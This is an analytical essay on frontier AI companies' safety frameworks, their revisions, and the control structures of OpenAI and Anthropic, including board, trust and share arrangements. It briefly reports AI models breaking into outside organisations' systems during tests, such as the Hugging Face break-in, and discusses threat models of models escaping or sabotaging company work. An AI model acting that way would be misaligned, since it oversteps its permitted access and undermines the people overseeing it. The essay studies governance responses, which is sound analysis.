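All three frameworks rely on if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability that its models do not yet have and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. Nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive, and models without the ability do not need the extra safeguards. But the company must recognise the ability when it appears, which has proved difficult.

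Anthropic (2023) published the first policy, modeling its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on laboratory biosafety levels. It rated its models at the time as ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. It also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

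Because a model's abilities can grow between tests, Anthropic's policy included a safety margin. The company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computation. The tests would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger. A model just below that level could grow fourfold before the next test and still have only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

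Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024, after 13 months, because the science of testing could not support such precise predictions. It also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, saying that frequent deadlines had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In a review of the framework's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin.

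### From test to safeguard: ASL-3 in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was putting its ASL-3 safeguards into use with the model Claude Opus 4, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). A model would cross the threshold for these safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

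In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4.

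Anthropic measured "uplift" by dividing each group's score by the control group's, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, and every participant had made critical errors. But the groups were small, and Anthropic gave the control score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the true average without AI was 20%, the Opus 4 group's score of 63% would mean an uplift of 3.15, which is above the lower limit.

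Other tests were just as inconclusive. In two sets of virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled out the danger and a score above 80% would have confirmed it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other. But it outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the threshold of 27.

Under Anthropic's policy, if the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic therefore activated ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 without having decided whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) left open a return to the weaker safeguards.

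The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One of these, described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, the limit would make them slow to copy and give staff more chance to notice a theft.

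Anthropic adopted safeguards that added computing costs and wrongly blocked some requests, in response to a danger it had not confirmed. This is good evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does. But Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards after its previous model, so it never had to choose between delaying a release and breaking its promise.

On 31 March 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each safety level before building models at the level below, calling the commitment unnecessarily complex. It partly kept the commitment, describing some ASL-4 dangers and testing Opus 4 for them, but it did not specify the ASL-4 safeguards.

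On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. The standard had required protection against all thieves except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that a would-be bioweapon maker was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. That is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic needed to meet it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared on the day of the launch.

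### How Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic changed its position on careless rivals in three steps. In a 2023 footnote, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Anthropic could substantially loosen the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

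By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 this reasoning became the basis of the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

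The effect is clearest at the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In 2025 Anthropic required at least enough security to stop foreign states from stealing such a model. It now recommends roughly that level of security to the industry, while its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely and publish risk reports, with no guarantee of safety. METR found that development at Anthropic had very roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that this threshold is at least close.

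Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. An April 2026 revision adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but does not commit the company to doing so.

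Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished, an example of the pacing problem within a single company.

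The other two reasons were that the US government had prioritised competitiveness over safety, and that no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but abandoning the promise openly was more honest.

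The new policy also added checks on Anthropic, which must now publish a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since late April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request such a review, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

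OpenAI's first framework had four risk levels and allowed the release of models rated Medium or below. In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI said the change made its commitments clearer.

The revision also removed persuasion from the framework, because OpenAI now wanted to track only risks that met criteria such as being severe, measurable and either sudden or irreversible. According to Fortune (2025), critics objected that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI also dropped its explicit category for unknown dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that this defeats the purpose of the category, since the company will now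 add such dangers only after somebody discovers them.

The most disputed addition lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

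OpenAI reached the top level of its framework, Critical, on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out cybersecurity abilities at that level in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections.

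The threshold and the Hugging Face break-in together led OpenAI to delay some training and add monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models due for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

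OpenAI was still designing safeguards after the danger had appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had noted that the company did not yet know how it would respond to Critical abilities. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule that only had to be met by release could not have stopped it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. It is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

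OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement may also trigger too late. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the threshold requires AI progress to run five times faster for several months, by which time about three years' worth of progress could have accumulated. It proposes stopping when METR's time horizon reaches two months. If that means about 330 working hours, today's best models, now at 27 hours, would reach it in roughly 13 months at the latest doubling time. An outside measure would be harder for a company to reinterpret, although METR has already had to replace tests that became too easy.

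Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it sharpened their definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas. Since February 2025 it has also warned in its framework that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do.

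### The Seoul commitments and outside checks

In May 2024, 16 companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

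The Seoul commitments make no exception for careless rivals, so Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with them. Anthropic could correctly reply that signatories choose their own thresholds, but that is also the commitments' main weakness. The commitments also carry no penalties. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring them.

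Outsiders have also disputed whether companies follow their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model rated High for cybersecurity without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Courts normally settle disputes over a statute's wording, but a company interprets its own voluntary framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, expressly left its chief executive or the official in charge of the policy to resolve ambiguities.

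Systematic checks of these frameworks are narrow. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Anthropic (2025), a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, includes a review by METR. The review covered the company's reasoning about that one danger, not the whole policy.

The state laws may not close this gap. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A state may therefore be unable to enforce a company's most demanding promises if they appear only in its voluntary framework.

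### Learning or retreat

Companies need to update their safety frameworks as their models change, so a revision alone is no sign of bad faith. Its timing helps to show whether the company has learned something or is backing away from a commitment, because a company has more reason to weaken a rule when following it is about to hurt its business. It also matters whether new evidence prompted the change and whether anyone outside the company had to approve it.

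| Change | Effect | Timing | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer gaps between tests | Looser | Seven months before ASL-3 | A year of experience with rushed tests |
| Anthropic, May 2025: fewer insiders covered | Looser | Eight days before ASL-3 | An argument about likely attackers |
| OpenAI, April 2025: clause on rivals | Potentially looser | 16 months before its first Critical model | No particular rival release cited |
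| Anthropic, February 2026: no unilateral pause | Looser | As one threshold became hard to rule out | Ambiguous tests; lack of government action |
| OpenAI, August 2026: tighter security and monitoring | Stricter | After a possible Critical result | Hugging Face break-in and tests of Astra |

Anthropic's October 2024 change looks most like learning from experience, although it also kept the company from missing another deadline. OpenAI's August 2026 change came late, but it made the rules stricter in response to a real incident. There was a reasonable argument for changing the insider rule, but the timing was suspicious.

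The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that such judgments were becoming more subjective than it liked. Its evidence that the tests were ambiguous was a good reason to write better tests but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the old policy already handled ambiguity by treating the threshold as crossed.

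None of these changes needed approval from anyone independent of the company. Anthropic's board had to consult the trust, and OpenAI's leadership made its own final decisions. An AI company could easily publish proposed changes in advance, as NIH did with its recombinant DNA rules, but Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics can respond by citing a 2023 footnote in which Anthropic warned that excusing one company's risks by pointing to another's would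 lead to a race to the bottom. Anthropic also conceded in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The disagreement depends on how one developer's pause affects its rivals, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer pauses, it falls to about 7.8%, a reduction of almost a fifth. But if the pause helps a careless rival grow until that rival's own risk is 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10.6%, higher than it was before the pause.

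Anthropic's argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist can choose the least protected model on the market, so one company's restraint achieves little while an equally capable rival model is available without safeguards. With loss of control, each developer adds a separate risk that its own model will escape or sabotage the company's work, and a developer that stops removes that risk whatever the others do. The break-ins of 2026 were examples of loss of control.

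Conditional promises to hold back could still work if each company could verify that the others were holding back too. Under Anthropic's policy, its promise to match competitors applies only when it has strong evidence about every relevant one, and the company admits that it will often lack this information. Until such evidence is available, each company can go ahead because it suspects that the others will.

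## Who controls the companies: OpenAI and Anthropic

Even a company with no rivals has a reason to release a model too early, because it keeps the revenue from the launch but pays for only part of any disaster. Suppose a delay costs a developer $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage. The delay prevents an expected 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile for society. But if courts would make the developer pay only a tenth of the damage, the delay saves the developer an expected $0.5 billion, which is less than the delay costs, so it launches.

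A delay would make financial sense only if the developer expected to pay at least a fifth of the damage, or $100 billion. Few companies could pay that much, and a company that goes bankrupt pays only what it has. Legislators can increase the share a developer expects to pay by raising liability. OpenAI and Anthropic instead tried to change who decides whether to launch, by giving power to people who are supposed to care about all the damage and to gain little or nothing from a launch.

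### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to demand a return. It soon needed more money for computers than donors would give. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but stayed under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

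The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to increase investors' profits. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped design this arrangement to protect OpenAI from market pressure, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

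TIME attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Microsoft had no board seat but could still exert pressure, because if the staff had moved, the directors would have controlled an almost empty company while the same people built the same models at Microsoft. OpenAI could not merge with Anthropic either, because Dario Amodei rejected that proposal the same month (Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025)).

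The crisis was an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety before profit. Press reports said safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. The directors also explained their decision badly, and staff might have supported them more if they had named a specific danger. Still, Altman was reinstated within a week, even though nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss him.

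### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors received ordinary shares without a cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the equity and the right to appoint and remove every director.

State attorneys general oversee charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Both set conditions. The agreement with California gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The conditions also require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. In the example above, directors who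 followed this rule would ignore the $1 billion that a delay costs investors.

It is harder to say whether they would follow it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She adds that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept some distance between the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

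Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, is more sceptical. He told Gioino that the new directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, and that Altman selected the current board. Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it has to be willing to confront Altman, as the 2023 board did.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its original purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, after former directors testified that Altman misled them. That leaves the two attorneys general as the main enforcers of the 2025 conditions. OpenAI also faces several wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT. If plaintiffs win such cases, developers will expect to pay for more of the damage they cause, which would partly correct the incentive in the example.

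OpenAI may also want to change the conditions. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would publish a prospectus for its own share offering before Anthropic set its share price, though Anthropic reached the market first. Fried said it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement because investors disliked the structure. The attorneys general could refuse, but they would be refusing a large employer that might say it needed the money to compete.

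### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who cannot have a financial stake in the company. The trust owns a single share, which earns no money but lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors.

The trust gained this power in stages. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced a board majority of trust-appointed directors only in April 2026. The trust then lost that majority when a seat became vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the board had three directors appointed by the trust and three appointed by shareholders by early October, and under the rules of the time Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

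The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the group looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees can take technical advice, but they would need confidence in it to oppose a chief executive who knows far more about the models than they do.

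### The founders' share

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling $81.3 billion of shares in an offering that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
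| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The general vote decides proposals put to shareholders and elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. If every holder of Class A stock voted against the founders' single Class F share, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Buying more Class A stock would not help, because the class never gets more than 49.9% of the vote, and issuing new shares does not dilute the founders' vote. Together, the trust and the founders can therefore elect the whole board.

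Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it. If no majority forms, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a proposal with 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes and pass. Public shareholders can decide the outcome only when no majority of founders agrees.

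The founders' power depends very little on how much of the company they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings at the end of September, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, to a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control most of the general vote.

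Founder control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*), which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would still elect most of the board, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but the trustees could lose their powers. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Any change would still need several groups to agree, which Stokel-Walker describes as very difficult. Anthropic defends such provisions in the filing as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if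 circumstances change". The filing also requires directors to keep to the company's public benefit provisions if the trust's share passes to someone else.

### Who can restrain founders and trustees

The trust is the main, though indirect, check on the founders. It cannot dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies it any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and the directors would then have to overrule Amodei. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide on releases. The trustees could also run out of time, since a company may release a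 model within days of confirming its dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thinks this could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

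Courts offer a weaker check. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, but members of the public whom the company harms cannot sue on that ground. Judges generally accept the balance chosen by directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. A benefit corporation's directors are therefore allowed to spend $1 billion to prevent $5 billion of damage to others, but a court would probably not require them to.

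OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements differ most in who could force the issue:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Its power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | Only through the directors it appoints |
| Who can restrain that body | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Founders and employees acting together |

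OpenAI has stronger rules on paper, and public officials can enforce them. Anthropic's trustees have less power than the directors of OpenAI's Foundation but are more independent of the business, since most of those directors also help run OpenAI's business.

Denying shareholders control also removes a source of pressure that sometimes favours safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through a similar kind of share. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Anthropic's founders can now defeat a shareholder proposal on safety as easily as a demand for higher profits.

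### The November statement and Amodei's defence

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". In it, the Center declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for caution to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. The signatories object that the company is moving towards self-improving AI, which it once warned about, and has dropped its promise to pause alone. The Center also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation.

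Signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI. They agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its reputation, but they are unlikely to agree on what it should have done instead, because some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

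Amodei had answered many of these charges in October, when the critic Nathan Calvin published a similar list that included the dropped pause, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a draft bill sent to Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei called several of these ordinary and replied with his own list, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes supporting California's SB 53, delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biological information aggressively, refusing to sell to Chinese-based companies, and accepting a damaging dispute with the US Defense Department. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

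In September, when critics suggested that Anthropic's warnings about AI were partly a pitch to investors, a company spokesperson replied that Anthropic had been calling for regulation for several years (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026)). That is true, and it makes a purely financial motive less likely, but it does not address the complaint about what the company asks legislators for in private.

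The charge about the pause is accurate, and the one about self-improvement largely is too. In its filing, the company tells investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, and calls this a "virtuous cycle". Amodei's examples show that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue for safety, but in each case its executives chose to do so. The trust is meant for cases where they choose otherwise, and so far nobody outside the company has seen the trust overrule them.

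### Money, staff and rivals

The offering is good evidence that a company can raise capital without giving up its structure. In June, Axios suggested that benefit-corporation status might lead some investors to discount the stock. In November, investors paid $81.3 billion for shares that give them no power to outvote anyone, even though the prospectus warned that the company might act against even their long-term financial interests. They had some reason to accept founder control. Technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Investors may also have paid so much because they do not expect the trust to cost them anything.

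Voting power does not protect a company from financial pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, against $131 billion in hand and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them only by growing quickly. A long delay to an important model would cost it far more than the $1 billion in the example. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, but they supply much of Anthropic's computing power, which gives them the kind of influence Microsoft had over OpenAI.

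Employees could again decide a dispute over control. At OpenAI, they held equity that the board's decision put at risk, and they sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees now own shares with a daily market price, and if Mowshowitz is right, they could join the founders in overruling the trust. The people with the most money at stake could then defeat the trustees, who are the only people required to have no financial stake. The founders' pledges to give away 80% only partly answer this objection. Each founder's stake is worth roughly $20 billion at the offering's valuation, so each would still keep about $4 billion, and someone who plans to donate $16 billion also wants the shares to hold their value.

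Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter argue that guardians with power over investors can damage their own cause. They found only three companies that had installed such guardians. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board kept the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the distributor permanent rights. The second case was OpenAI's crisis, in which the directors removed Altman, but he returned and they lost their seats. Many safety researchers later left.

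Before Anthropic's offering, Fried considered its trust the better model because a large majority of investors could abolish it. He expected that this would make trustees "back off" if investors strongly objected, which would prevent another Ben & Jerry's. But investors will object most strongly to the most expensive delays, and a trust that gives way on those protects the mission only when doing so costs investors little. Three cases are also too few to show that guardians usually fail, and one of the three has yet to face a crisis.

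Competition limits even a board that nobody can remove. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 wrote that the company's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). They believe no rival would behave as responsibly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it will lose to rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI.

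Suppose, in the example at the start, that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, so the delay removes only a tenth of the 1% risk. The delay would then prevent $0.5 billion of expected damage at a cost of $1 billion. Directors who owned no shares and counted every dollar of harm to everyone else would still launch. They would delay only if doing so removed at least a fifth of the risk, and that share depends on what their competitors do.

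## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible for the companies to slow down together. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and rules can catch up. The signatories feared that companies would soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They wanted the government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown, because no company or country would want to go first, but they did not ask for the slowdown to begin yet.

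They acted before any disaster but after the first warnings. That summer, several companies' models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests.

### From petition to accord

The signatories included Amodei. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

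On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should now improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also argued that the break-ins had done little damage only because the models involved were not more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

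He proposed three steps that need not happen strictly in order. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both men's companies, wrote "Dario is right". He soon added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

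President Trump rejected the idea within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). But on 29 September he gathered the companies' leaders at the White House to sign a voluntary safety accord. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

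### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have desks, access badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessors (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). They would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished products and how the company trains its models.

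Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is weak because bank supervisors work for the government, which can punish the bank. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's staff earn to eventually apply for jobs there. If the company or its investors matched staff pay, the evaluators would depend on that money instead.

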